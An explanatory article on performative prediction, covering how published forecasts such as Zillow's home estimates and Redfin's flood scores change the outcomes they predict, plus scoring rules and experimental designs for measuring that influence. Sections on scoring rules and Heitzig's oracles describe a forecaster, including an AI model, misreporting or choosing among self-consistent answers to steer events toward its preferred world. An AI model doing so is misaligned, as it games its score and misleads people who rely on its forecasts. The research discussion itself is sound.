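*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives an extreme example. An event's chance of happening is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point below it otherwise. A calibrated forecaster has to mix forecasts very close to 50 percent, which gives an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Always forecasting 0 percent, or always 100 percent, gives an error of only 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should sometimes steer events as well as describe them. That may suit a school that wants its students to graduate, but it is questionable as a definition of accuracy. The outcome is nearly certain only because of the forecast, and the score is equally good whether the event almost always or almost never happens.

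Retraining leads to the stable model under certain conditions. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges if

ε < γ ÷ β

where ε measures how much the outcomes shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ ÷ γ. For the squared error of a single number, β and γ are equal, so retraining converges if the outcome moves by less than the forecast does. This matches the beach table, where the forecasts approach 600 when b is 0.5 or −0.5 and move away when it is 1.5 or −1.5. If the response has a jump, as in the Covid example, a retrained model can alternate forever between forecasting a wave and forecasting none.

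### When an honest forecast scores badly

The Brier score, a standard way to grade probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the forecast has no influence on the outcome, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

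Influence can destroy the property. Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance q that a new restaurant will survive its first year, and lenders and customers read it. The actual chance is then 0.2 + 0.6q. The honest forecast is the fixed point, 0.5. The expected Brier score has two parts, one for the unpredictability of the event and one for the gap between the forecast and the actual chance:

| Forecast | Actual chance | Unpredictability | Misreporting | Expected score |
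|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast gets the worst score. A forecaster who cares only about the score will say the restaurant is certain to survive or certain to fail, and will have no preference between the two.

When a forecast has less influence on the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is closer to the actual chance. If the honest forecast is 70 percent and the pass-through is 0.15, the best-scoring forecast is about 74 percent, and publishing it makes the actual chance about 71 percent. If the pass-through is 0.4, the best-scoring forecast is 100 percent, but publishing it raises the actual chance to only 82 percent.

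Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations with modest influence and exactly one fixed point in which a forecast other than the fixed point scores better. If the response to the forecast is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the chance that the best-scoring forecast is honest is zero, leaving aside forecasts that rule out some outcome completely.

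They also showed that, for a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast differs from the actual chance by at most half the pass-through, so a pass-through of 0.4 allows an error of up to 20 percentage points. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses to the forecast, the average error was 0.10, on a scale where two forecasts that give 100% to different outcomes are 1.41 apart.

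This problem mostly doesn't affect home values. Moving a probability toward 0 or 1 makes the event more predictable, but raising a home's estimate from $400,000 to $440,000 probably does little to reduce the randomness in its sale price. If so, the expected squared error is (1 − a)²(z − v)² plus a constant, which is lowest when the estimate equals v. Zillow therefore gains nothing by misreporting a value it knows. It could still improve its score by increasing a, for example by displaying the estimate more prominently.

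### Repairing the incentives

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a better scoring rule can make the forecast as close to honest as desired, provided that whoever sets the rule knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence. A forecaster gains more from steering the outcome when the reward for a correct forecast rises steeply with the probability, and loses more from misreporting when that reward curves sharply. The reward therefore has to curve sharply relative to its slope. An exponential function can meet this requirement because raising its growth rate increases its curvature more than its slope.

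Such a rule is hard to use because the stakes vary enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. An AI model trained this way might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. They also prove that every scoring rule solving the problem has this flaw, and that the flaw worsens exponentially as the required accuracy increases.

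With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule, however impractical, can eliminate all error. When the forecast's influence on the outcome is weak, the smallest achievable error is at least proportional to that influence. A forecaster predicting whether a house will sell above, at or below its list price would face this limit.

Boeken and colleagues propose avoiding it by scoring only an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the actual distribution of outcomes. In the restaurant example, this would leave only the misreporting column, where the honest forecast scores zero. The actual chance is unknown, but repeated cases can be used to estimate the gap. If two independent restaurants have the same forecast and the same actual chance, the product of their errors is, on average, the square of the gap. The difficulty is finding cases similar enough to pair in this way.

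Another solution is to keep the forecaster from gaining by its influence. In ordinary retraining, the developer collects outcomes and fits the model to them as though its forecasts had not affected them. The model isn't rewarded for making outcomes more predictable, and if the process converges, it converges on an honest forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues obtain a similar result for prediction markets. If every trader is small, none can move the market's forecast enough to gain much by steering the event, so the market price ends up close to a fixed point.

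### More than one honest forecast

More than one forecast can be honest. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast, and their reactions make forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent self-consistent. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at both 10 and 90 percent, so a forecaster who wanted the best score would be indifferent between a bank that is probably safe and one that will probably collapse.

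The forecast that retraining settles on depends on where the model happens to start. With the response in this example, a model that starts at 55 percent will drift down to 10 percent and one that starts at 65 percent will drift up to 90 percent, after which both will have excellent records of accuracy.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) addresses AI systems that only answer questions. Heitzig does not try to remove the influence of their answers, because people want that influence. But a system with several self-consistent answers could pick the one that leads to the world it prefers. To prevent this, Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities according to a fixed rule, which leaves it no choice of answer.

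For simple questions, and under a mild assumption about how people react, the set is a range from the chance of the event with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. If the bank had a 30 percent chance of a run without a forecast, and the fixed point were 10 percent, the system would report 10 to 30 percent. If the event doesn't depend on the forecast, the range is a single number.

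The range of 10 to 30 percent leaves out the possibility that a forecast of 90 percent would also come true. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-consistent forecast, here a range of 10 to 90 percent. That range is more complete, but it would hardly help a depositor decide whether to withdraw her money.

### Which standard to use

A home buyer has good reason to care what a house would sell for without a published estimate. In the earlier example with a pass-through of 0.7, Zillow's $440,000 estimate raises the price she pays from $400,000 to $428,000. If Zillow corrects the estimate to $400,000 before she sells, she will lose $28,000 even though the house and the market have not changed. She would get little warning of this loss from the estimate's measured error, which is $12,000.

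Heitzig objects to counterfactual forecasts in general, because a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it no longer applies once someone has read it. This is a good objection if the forecast will stay in place. A seller who needs to know whether the sale will pay off her mortgage should want to know what buyers will pay when they can see the Zestimate. The objection is less convincing for the buyer, because the estimate may change while she owns the house.

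A planner usually needs a fixed point, which is a forecast that is still accurate after people respond to it. Suppose an agriculture department forecasts the price of wheat, and farmers plant more when they expect a high price. If the department publishes the high price that would have prevailed without its forecast, farmers will plant more wheat and the actual price will be lower than the forecast. The farmers need a forecast that already accounts for this extra planting.

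For an official facing an epidemic, a conditional forecast, which predicts the outcome under a given response, is better than an unconditional one. If a warning leads to measures that prevent a wave, the forecast's measured error will be large, but that does not make the forecaster incompetent. A fair test of the forecaster's skill compares the forecast with what would have happened without the warning.

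Measured error has the advantage that anyone can calculate it, but it depends on which outcomes are available. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn from a sample, such as an app's existing users, and then make forecasts about a wider population. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite. Home sales could produce a mild form of this problem, because Zillow's error rates exclude overvalued homes that owners withdraw from the market.

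Counterfactual error is the better measure of how well a model values homes, and the only one of the three that doesn't improve just because people rely on the model more. But calculating it requires an estimate of the pass-through, which is still quite uncertain.

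## Study designs that separate foresight from influence

The surest way to tell foresight from influence is to change what people see and check whether the outcome changes too. The Zestimate studies described so far relied on changes that Zillow made for its own reasons. Zillow and other publishers of forecasts could learn much more by randomly choosing which estimates to show.

### Withholding estimates at random

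Zillow could pick several thousand homes at random and keep calculating and storing their estimates without showing them to anyone. When one of these homes sold, its hidden estimate could not have affected the price, so the gap between the estimate and the sale price would be the counterfactual error, plus or minus some chance variation in the sale. Published estimates would have smaller errors because sale prices had moved toward them, and the difference in error between the two groups would measure the influence.

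To detect the effect of publishing estimates on prices, the experimenter has to compare the size of the errors in published and hidden estimates. Average prices would not reveal the effect if estimates are too high about as often as they are too low, because publishing them would raise some prices and lower others, leaving the average the same. Suppose the counterfactual errors have a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 8 percent, and luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 6 percent. The total errors in hidden estimates would then have a standard deviation of 10 percent. A pass-through of 0.15 would reduce this to about 9.1 percent for published estimates, and the median absolute error would fall from 6.7 to 6.1 percent.

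If Zillow's errors followed a bell curve, about 820 sales in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Its real errors include more large misses than a bell curve would, so a few thousand sales per group is a safer target. That is still a small share of the several million homes sold each year.

The experiment could go wrong in several ways. Zillow already hides an estimate when its range is too wide, so buyers might take a missing estimate as a bad sign. An owner might remember last year's estimate, so Zillow would have to start hiding it long before she listed. And if a high estimate encourages owners to list, or leads them to overprice and then withdraw, the homes that sell will differ between the groups despite random assignment. Zillow should therefore track every home in the experiment, including those that never sell.

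Published estimates can also make home prices less noisy, as in Malik and Manzoor's model, and an analyst who ignored this would overstate the pass-through from estimates to prices. Withholding estimates is the best way to measure the total effect of publication, including any effect of having an estimate at all. To measure pass-through alone, the publisher has to show different estimates for similar homes.

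### Adding noise to the displayed number

A publisher can create such differences by adding a small random number, or noise, to each estimate before displaying it. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposed this for large systems such as search engines, where engineers may not know how the rest of the software should behave if they switch a predictor off. The method checks whether today's noise affects tomorrow's predictions. For homes, the analyst can check sale prices directly. The noise is unrelated to new kitchens or good schools, so homes with positive noise can sell for more only if somebody responded to the displayed number. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) relates the method to instrumental variables for this reason.

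The estimated pass-through is the covariance of price and noise divided by the variance of the noise. Its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to throw it off, is roughly

standard error = price scatter ÷ (size of noise × √number of sales)

Price scatter is the spread of sale prices around the original estimate, before the noise. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study needs the true pass-through to be 2.8 standard errors above zero. Rearranging gives

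number of sales = (2.8 × price scatter ÷ (size of noise × pass-through))²

With a scatter of 10 percent, noise of 1 percent and a pass-through of 0.15, this is (2.8 × 10 ÷ 0.15)², or about 35,000 sales. The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Price scatter | Noise | Pass-through | Sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.15 | 35,000 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.15 | 8,700 |
| 20% | 1% | 0.15 | 140,000 |
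| 10% | 1% | 0.08 | 120,000 |
| 60% | 1% | 0.15 | 1,250,000 |

The last row shows what happens if the analyst ignores the original estimate. House prices vary widely, and a spread of 60 percent would be much larger than the noise. Wager and colleagues show that subtracting what the original prediction explains makes the result more precise. Zillow can do this because it has the original estimates, but an outsider who saw only the displayed numbers could not.

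*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* points out that more noise makes the influence easier to measure but the published numbers less accurate. The loss of accuracy is tiny at these levels, since noise of 1 percent would raise a spread of 10 percent to about 10.05 percent.

Once the analyst knows the pass-through, a, they can calculate the unpublished price with the earlier formula, v = (p − az) ÷ (1 − a), where z is the estimate including the noise. Suppose the model values a house at $440,000, the noise raises the estimate to $444,400, and the house sells for $406,660. With a pass-through of 0.15, the unpublished price is $400,000.

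A study of 35,000 sales could detect the influence but not measure it precisely. The confidence interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.25, which would put the unpublished price of this house between $394,000 and $405,000. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side of the estimate would take about 150,000 sales.

Adding noise to Zillow's home estimates shows how people respond to small changes, but the results may not hold for large ones, since people may dismiss an estimate that is 20 percent off. It also can't show what happens when a home has no estimate. Zillow would have to keep the same noise on a home from well before listing until the sale, because owners would mostly average out a number that jumped up and down every few days.

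Wager and colleagues tried their method on about 100,000 records from a search engine. They used half of the records to fit the model and added artificial feedback to the other half, and the method roughly recovered the shape of that feedback. The test confirms that the statistics work, but it did not measure anybody's reaction to a real prediction.

### The Redfin flood-risk experiment

Redfin ran a randomized experiment in the housing market using forecasts of flooding rather than prices. *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experiment covered 17,455,506 users of Redfin's website and app between October 1, 2020 and January 3, 2021. Redfin randomly assigned 8,730,329 of them to see a flood score on every home's page. The other 8,725,177 saw the same pages without the score.

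The scores came from the First Street Foundation, a nonprofit that models climate risks, and ran from 1 (minimal risk) to 10 (extreme risk). Users also saw each home's chance of flooding over the next 30 years. The information appeared about two-thirds of the way down the page, and users could not filter their searches by it. Sellers did not know about the experiment.

The scores had no clear effect on the average user's browsing. The researchers focused on 1.3 million registered users, who were more likely to buy. Those among them who had been looking at homes with severe or extreme risk switched to homes with flood scores 4.7 percent lower on average, and 11.8 percent lower by the ninth week. Redfin's earlier press release, *Homebuyers With Access to Flood Risk Data Bid on Lower Risk Homes*, gave a figure of 25 percent after nine weeks, but only for people who had been viewing extreme-risk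 homes.

The effect on offers was much larger than the effect on browsing. In the high-risk group, people who saw the scores made offers on homes with flood scores 57 percent lower than other users did, and the homes they bought had scores 59 percent lower. Both groups were about equally likely to tour a home or make an offer. The direction of these results is believable, but the size is doubtful. Far fewer people make offers than browse, and the 57 percent has a standard error of about 20 points. It would also be strange for a modest change in browsing to produce such a large change in buying, unless many people look at risky waterfront homes they don't intend to buy.

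The experiment was less well suited to measuring prices because it randomly assigned users rather than homes. Any home could attract some viewers who saw its score and some who did not. This mix varied by chance, so Fairweather and colleagues checked whether homes with more viewers who had seen the score sold for less relative to their list prices.

Across all sales, the share of informed viewers had no statistically significant effect on price. For high-risk homes away from the waterfront, having all viewers informed rather than none significantly lowered the price, by about $6,800, or 1.7 percent. For high-risk homes outside the federal flood zones, the drop was about $5,300, or 1.3 percent. There was no clear effect for waterfront homes or homes inside the zones.

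This pattern makes sense, since buyers can see that a house on a river might flood without checking its score. But when researchers divide their data into several groups, some results can be significant by chance. The team registered the trial publicly in October 2024 (Metcalfe, 2024), almost four years after the experiment ended, so the registration can't confirm that they chose these groups in advance.

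Fairweather and colleagues also estimate that prices of high-risk homes would fall by about $85,000, or 21 percent, if every buyer in the country had the scores. About 40 percent of Redfin's users took part, and Redfin had about 20 percent of the market, so they reason that informing all the participants would reach only 8 percent of buyers. Dividing $6,800 by 0.08 gives $85,000.

This figure deserves little weight because it assumes the effect keeps growing in a straight line far beyond the range the experiment tested. It also depends on how the researchers counted informed viewers. They describe the measure in their regression as a share of all Redfin viewers, not just participants. If that is correct, a share of 100 percent would represent 20 percent of the market, and the same calculation would give $34,000, or 8.5 percent.

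Fairweather and colleagues say that the ideal experiment for studying prices would randomly assign flood scores to homes. An experiment on the Zestimate should also use random assignment. The Zestimate predicts the price itself, whereas a flood score can lower a home's price without changing the chance of a flood, so floods remain a fair test of the score.

Redfin gave the scores to everyone after the experiment. Zillow announced its own version, also using First Street's data, in the fall of 2024 but removed the scores in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Zillow Deleting Home Climate Risk Scores Reveals Limits of Data* (2025). The removal affected more than a million listings and followed complaints from California's largest listing service that flood assessments were inaccurate, according to The Real Deal's *Zillow drops climate risk scores after industry pushback* (2025).

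Inman's *Zillow reverses course and removes climate data from listings* (2025) reports the listing service's objection that most of the predictions had not changed for almost five years and had proved very wrong. Five years without a flood is weak evidence of one home's risk over 30 years. A fair test would compare flood rates across large groups of homes with different scores.

The climate section of Zillow's listings now links to the scores on First Street's website instead of showing them. Federal flood zones and an optional map of climate risks remain on Zillow. Researchers could compare the prices of high-risk and low-risk homes before and after the change. They would measure the effect of putting the scores one click further away, and would have to rule out other causes, such as rising insurance costs.

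### Why Compass's banned listings are not a control group

In July 2026, the real estate brokerage Compass published a comparison that looks a little like a withholding experiment (Real Estate News, *Compass data suggests listing on Zillow comes at a cost*, 2026). Compass compared 296,160 of its listings that appeared on Zillow between January 2025 and May 2026 with 806 that Zillow had banned. The median banned home sold for 100 percent of its list price, and the median home on Zillow for 98.7 percent.

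Compass called the difference a "Zillow tax" of 1.3 percent, or $5,590 on a $430,000 home. Its chief executive, Robert Reffkin, blamed the information Zillow displays, including price cuts, days on the market and Zestimates below a home's value.

Zillow's rules exclude homes that agents have already marketed privately, as National Mortgage News explains in *Compass loses bid to temporarily block Zillow listing rules*. Whether a home is banned therefore depends on a decision by the owner and the agent, not on chance. Owners who start with private marketing may be in less of a hurry, or live where homes sell easily. Their agents can also test a price on a few buyers before setting the public one, which would bring the list price closer to the sale price.

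The ratio of sale price to list price is also a poor measure of what sellers gain. Two identical houses could both sell for $430,000 but have ratios of 100 and 98.7 percent because one owner asked $430,000 and the other asked $435,660.

The two groups also come from different periods. Zillow banned its first listing in July 2025 and had banned only 48 by November 14, according to *Zillow's Listing Ban and Violation Metrics* (2025), so at least 758 of the 806 bans came later. The other group includes homes listed from January 2025 onward. A change in the market between these periods could by itself produce a gap between the groups.

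Sara Coers, who directs a center for real estate studies at Indiana University Indianapolis, criticized both the unequal group sizes and the lack of evidence that Compass had controlled for other differences. The second criticism is more serious, because 806 sales would be enough to measure the average ratio to within about 0.7 points if the ratios had a spread of 10 percent.

Even if Zillow banned homes at random, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the Zestimate, because a banned home also loses Zillow's audience. Real Estate News notes that Compass did not say whether the banned homes appeared on other sites.

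Zillow's chief economist, Mischa Fisher, raised a similar objection to another Compass study, which found that sellers gained by marketing privately first. Fisher told RISMedia that most homes in the study had failed to sell privately before they reached the open market, so it provided little evidence about homes that did sell privately. But the objection also applies to Zillow's own finding that private sales, which it opposes, cost owners 1.3 percent, because the owners chose how to sell. Compass's finding of a 1.3 percent loss from the kind of sale it opposes also comes from data where owners made that choice.

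### Accidents of publication

Without an experiment, researchers can look for differences in what people saw that arose for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Zillow's algorithm updates can create such differences, as can a fixed publication date. Risteska (2020), in *Learning from Past Prices*, studied the British government's release of home sale prices. Since March 2012, the Land Registry has published each month's sales in England and Wales on the twentieth working day of the following month. If February's prices come out on March 28, an owner who lists a home on March 25 can't look them up, but one who lists on March 30 can.

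Risteska compared asking prices in the two weeks around each release with recent sale prices of homes in the same postal district that had the same building type and number of rooms. When a recent sale price was 10 percent higher, asking prices were about 8.3 percent higher. Asking prices follow such sales closely whether or not the owner has seen them, because similar homes have similar values.

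Publication strengthened the link between sale prices and asking prices by 0.45 percentage points, so a 10 percent higher sale price raised asking prices by an extra 0.045 percent, or about £135 on a £300,000 home. Risteska argues that this is an underestimate, because homes listed before the release were closer in time to the sales, and their asking prices should have followed sale prices more closely. Comparing the result with the same days of the month before March 2012, when there were no regular releases, nearly doubled the estimate.

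The effect is small partly because it covers one sale among many, and partly because it includes owners who never looked at the data or had already heard the prices from an agent. The estimate could be wrong if some owners wait for the release before listing and differ from those who don't. The Land Registry publishes past prices, not forecasts, but the same comparison would work for any forecast with a fixed release date if people don't already know its contents.

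A larger disruption occurred in Chicago in May 2026, when the local listing service cut off Zillow's access to data on 43,000 properties in a dispute over private listings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chicago Zillow Listings Disappear After Local Group Yanks Data* (2026). Researchers could compare prices there with prices in similar cities, but they would have only one affected market, and buyers lost the listings as well as Zillow's price estimates.

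### Sealed forecasts and unexposed data

A forecaster can also prevent influence by sealing a forecast until the outcome is known, either by depositing it with a third party or by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Either method proves that the forecast existed at a certain time and that nobody revised it later. Zillow's history graphs can't prove this because Zillow recalculates them.

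Sealing a forecast keeps it from influencing the outcome, but other published forecasts still can. Suppose a new company seals its home-price estimates while Zillow publishes its own, both have errors of 8 percent, and Zillow's pass-through is 0.15, meaning that 15 percent of its error carries into the sale price. If the new model makes the same mistakes as Zillow's, its measured error falls to 6.8 percent. If its mistakes are unrelated, its measured error rises slightly, to 8.1 percent. Sealed tests therefore favor models that resemble the one people already follow.

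Sealing also doesn't remove the influence of earlier forecasts from the data a model learned from. For that, the forecaster needs cases that no forecast has influenced. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) study this problem in medicine in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. One of their examples is a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases. A new model trained on data from these women would therefore underestimate the risk.

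One solution is a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat these patients without one, and developers train the next model only on data from this group. Patients who had a score but received no treatment can't serve the same purpose, because the score helped determine who went untreated.

A larger holdout set produces a better model but leaves more people without a score. Under the researchers' assumptions, the total loss grows with the two-thirds power of the population. A health system with eight times as many patients would have four times the total loss, or half as much per patient.

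Zillow could likewise train a model only on homes with hidden estimates, to directly predict what a home would sell for if its estimate weren't published. A few thousand sales are too few to train a national model from scratch, but they could show where the main model needs correction. Zillow would have to keep those estimates hidden, and the owners would still see neighbors' asking prices that other estimates had influenced.

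### Statistical correction

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, by Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Frances Ding and Yixin Wang, examines when a forecast's influence can be estimated from ordinary records, which would be much cheaper than running an experiment. Their method trains a second model to predict the outcome from both the case's features and the forecast that people saw. The analyst can then change the forecast given to the second model and see how the predicted outcome changes.

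A study usually cannot separate a forecast's foresight from its influence if the forecast is a fixed function of the same features that affect the outcome. Suppose that estimated home prices and sale prices both rise by $200 for each extra square foot. Buyers may value a square foot at $200 and ignore the estimate. Or they may value it at $170 and pay 15 cents more for each extra dollar in the estimate, which adds the other $30. The sales data would be identical in both cases, so collecting more of it would not help.

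The researchers prove that any of three conditions can solve the problem. The simplest is randomness in the forecasts, as in the noise design. It works for any forecast that had some chance of appearing for that kind of case, so an analyst who has seen only noise of 1 or 2 percent can't use it to predict the effect of a 20 percent change.

The second condition is that the forecasting model is more complicated than the direct link between features and outcomes. If buyers' valuations rise in a straight line with floor area but the estimates follow a curve, any curve in the sale prices must come from the estimates. The third condition is that the forecasts take discrete values, such as flood scores from 1 to 10. Flood risk rises gradually across homes, so a sudden drop in price where the score changes from 6 to 7 would suggest that the score caused it.

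Both these conditions also require separability, meaning that a forecast's effect does not depend on the features of the case. Without separability, a jump in the score can be used to estimate the effect only for homes near that jump.

The first two conditions don't fit the Zestimate well. Its model is complicated because house prices are, so there is little reason to think buyers value homes by a simpler rule. Separability also looks doubtful, since Malik and Manzoor found that people rely on estimates more for cheap homes than for expensive ones. The third condition doesn't apply because Zillow's estimates aren't limited to a few separate values.

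Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method by adding simulated influence to American census data on incomes. When none of the conditions held, the second model was worse at predicting outcomes under a new forecasting model if its inputs included the forecast, because it had attributed the whole relationship to the forecast. Even a little noise in the original forecasts fixed this. The method also needs a record of the forecasts that people saw, which standard research datasets rarely include.

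### Neighbors, rival sites and whole markets

These designs mostly assume that one home's estimate affects only that home. But an owner whose estimate is hidden can look up the house next door or check Redfin. If she finds nearly the same number in either place, hiding the Zestimate will appear to make no difference, even if she relies heavily on online estimates. The experiment would measure what the Zestimate adds to other information, which may be much less than the combined influence of all estimates.

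Experiments that add noise to home estimates can similarly miss the effect of neighboring estimates. Suppose a home's price rises by 0.10 percent when its own estimate rises by 1 percent, and by 0.20 percent when the average estimate nearby rises by 1 percent. An experiment that adds separate noise to each home's estimate would find only the first effect. If Zillow then raised every estimate in the neighborhood by 10 percent, prices would rise by 3 percent instead of the 1 percent implied by the experiment.

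The Redfin experiment has a version of this problem too. Fairweather and colleagues assume that showing a score to one user does not affect another. But if informed buyers avoid a risky house, an uninformed buyer faces less competition for it and may pay less. The researchers' explanation of the price drop depends on this effect. The effect probably distorted their comparison of users only slightly, because the informed group was a small part of the market.

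The remedy is to randomize whole markets. Zillow could shift every estimate in a town by the same small, random percentage, or hide all of them, and compare towns. This includes the effects of neighbors, but it requires many towns because each one counts as a single observation. If local prices drift apart by about 3 percent for other reasons, detecting a pass-through of 0.15 with random shifts of 1 percent would take about 3,100 towns. Shifts of 3 percent would reduce this to about 350.

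Zillow could also vary the share of hidden estimates, hiding none in some towns, half in others and all in the rest. Comparing homes with and without visible estimates in the same town would show the effect of a home's own estimate. The effect of neighbors' estimates would show up in a comparison of homes with visible estimates across towns. Estimates on rival sites would still be a problem unless those sites joined the experiment.

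### Is it acceptable to show altered numbers?

An owner who sees a deliberately lowered estimate may accept less for her home. If Zillow lowered a $440,000 estimate by 1 percent and the pass-through was 0.15, she would lose about $660. The buyer would gain the same amount, but neither agreed to take part. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list users' welfare and the value of the service among the reasons a company may avoid random forecasts. They also note that regulation keeps lenders from setting interest rates at random to see who repays.

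Adding 1 percent noise to Zillow's estimates would do little harm, because off-market estimates typically miss by 7 percent and routine model updates already change them by much more than 1 percent. One update raised the estimate for a Boston home by 21 percent, and nobody asked the owner first. But this doesn't fully answer the objection to adding noise without asking owners. Zillow updates its model to make the estimates better, while noise makes them slightly worse, and people reasonably expect a company to show them the number it believes.

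Zillow could reduce the harm by announcing that it tests its estimates in this way and by limiting the size of the changes. Wager and colleagues suggest that if the largest changes do the most harm, every prediction should move up or down by the same amount. Moving each estimate up or down by 1 percent would be as informative as adding bell-curve noise with the same spread, and no owner's estimate would change by more than that.

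A better solution is to randomize the timing of real updates. When Zillow has a new algorithm ready, it could switch a random half of homes to it immediately and the rest six months later. Zillow would then display only numbers it was willing to publish anyway. If the revisions had a spread of 5 percent and the price scatter was 10 percent, about 5,600 sales would be enough to detect a pass-through of 0.15. Half of the owners would wait longer for a more accurate estimate, but companies often introduce new software gradually.

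Withholding an estimate deprives people of information but does not deceive them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that giving everyone a score can be less ethical than withholding some, because all the scores then come from a model trained on distorted data. This argument is strongest in medicine, where a wrong score can lead to a death. At a pass-through of 0.15, the distortion in house prices is modest, so the case for withholding estimates from owners is weaker, but owners also lose less than patients do by going without one.

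### The designs compared

| Design | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hide estimates at random | Total effect of publication; counterfactual error | Owners can see neighbors' estimates and rival sites |
| Add random noise | Pass-through of small changes | Needs many sales; misses the effect of having any estimate |
| Randomize the timing of updates | Pass-through of real revisions | Some people get the better model late |
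| Randomize whole markets | Influence including neighbors' estimates | Needs hundreds or thousands of markets |
| Compare cases around a release date | Effect of newly published information | Some people already know it or wait for it |
| Seal forecasts until the outcome | Accuracy without the forecast's own influence | Other published forecasts still affect the outcome |
| Train only on unexposed cases | The unpublished outcome | Few cases, and some people must go without forecasts |
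| Correct statistically | Influence, from existing records | Depends on conditions that the Zestimate probably doesn't meet |

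## Whether influential estimates help buyers and sellers

An estimate can change a home's sale price and still leave both buyer and seller better off. An error rate can't show whether this happens, because it only measures how close the estimate came to the price. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* tries to measure the benefit directly and finds that both sides gain on average. Malik and Manzoor's model implies that some sellers could lose. The two models differ mainly in whether they assume people know how accurate the estimates are.

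### Holding out for a better match

*Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* models the Zestimate as a noisy signal of a home's uncertain value and finds that most of the benefit comes from making sellers more patient.

In the earlier example, the owner's own guess of $440,000 matches the Zestimate. Without the Zestimate, she accepts $425,000 from a buyer who would have paid up to $430,000. With it, she might refuse and sell a month later for $445,000 to someone who loves the garden and values the house at $460,000. After $3,000 in waiting costs, she would be $17,000 better off. The buyer's surplus, which is what the home is worth to the buyer minus the price, would be $15,000 instead of $5,000. The first buyer would lose a bargain and have to keep looking, so a higher average surplus doesn't mean every buyer gains.

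The researchers couldn't observe Pittsburgh without the Zestimate, so they built a structural model, a set of equations describing how sellers and buyers make decisions. They fit the model to data on 4,027 properties listed in 140 Pittsburgh neighborhoods between February and October 2019, then used it to simulate the market without the Zestimate.

The journal's publisher, in INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), reports that the Zestimate raised buyer surplus by 5.94 percent and seller profit by 4.36 percent. NYU Stern's *Zillow’s Zestimate*, written before the paper's publication, has the same averages. Carnegie Mellon's summary, Miller's *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market*, has slightly lower ones, perhaps from a different version of the paper:

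| Gain from the Zestimate | INFORMS | Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer surplus, average | 5.94% | 5.4% |
| Poor neighborhoods | 9.09% | 8.3% |
| Midrange neighborhoods | not given | 3.2% |
| Rich neighborhoods | 7.26% | 6% |
| Seller profit, average | 4.36% | 4.2% |
| Poor neighborhoods | 4.78% | nearly 5% |
| Midrange neighborhoods | not given | 3.7% |
| Rich neighborhoods | 4.21% | 4% |

In the INFORMS figures, buyers' gains in both poor and rich neighborhoods are above the average. Both can be above it because gains were smallest in midrange neighborhoods, according to Miller's figures.

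The gains are percentages of surplus and profit, so they may be modest in dollars. A buyer whose surplus would otherwise have been $20,000 gains about $1,200.

Buyers and sellers both gained on average, which one of the researchers calls a "win-win", but the gains were uneven. According to INFORMS, buyer surplus rose for 73 percent of homes with estimates that were too high, while seller profit rose for only 44 percent of homes with estimates that were too low. NYU Stern notes that low estimates can reduce sale prices and high ones can delay sales.

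Miller reports that the model leaves out bidding wars and assumes that buyers look at one property at a time. Both simplifications could exaggerate the seller's gain. An owner who holds out for $445,000 may lose her buyer to a similar house down the street. In a bidding war, rival buyers would push up the price even if she had no idea what the house was worth.

The benefit is also smaller if people could simply turn to Redfin or an agent instead.

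### Less accurate estimates, larger gains

Zestimates are less accurate in poor neighborhoods, yet buyers and sellers there gain more from them. According to the researchers, this is because they are less certain about home values to begin with, so they learn a lot even from a rough estimate.

The table illustrates this with invented errors. It assumes that people's own errors are unrelated to the estimate's, and that they give more weight to the more accurate source:

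| Neighborhood | People's own error | Estimate's error | Error using both | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20% | 15% | 12.0% | 8.0 points |
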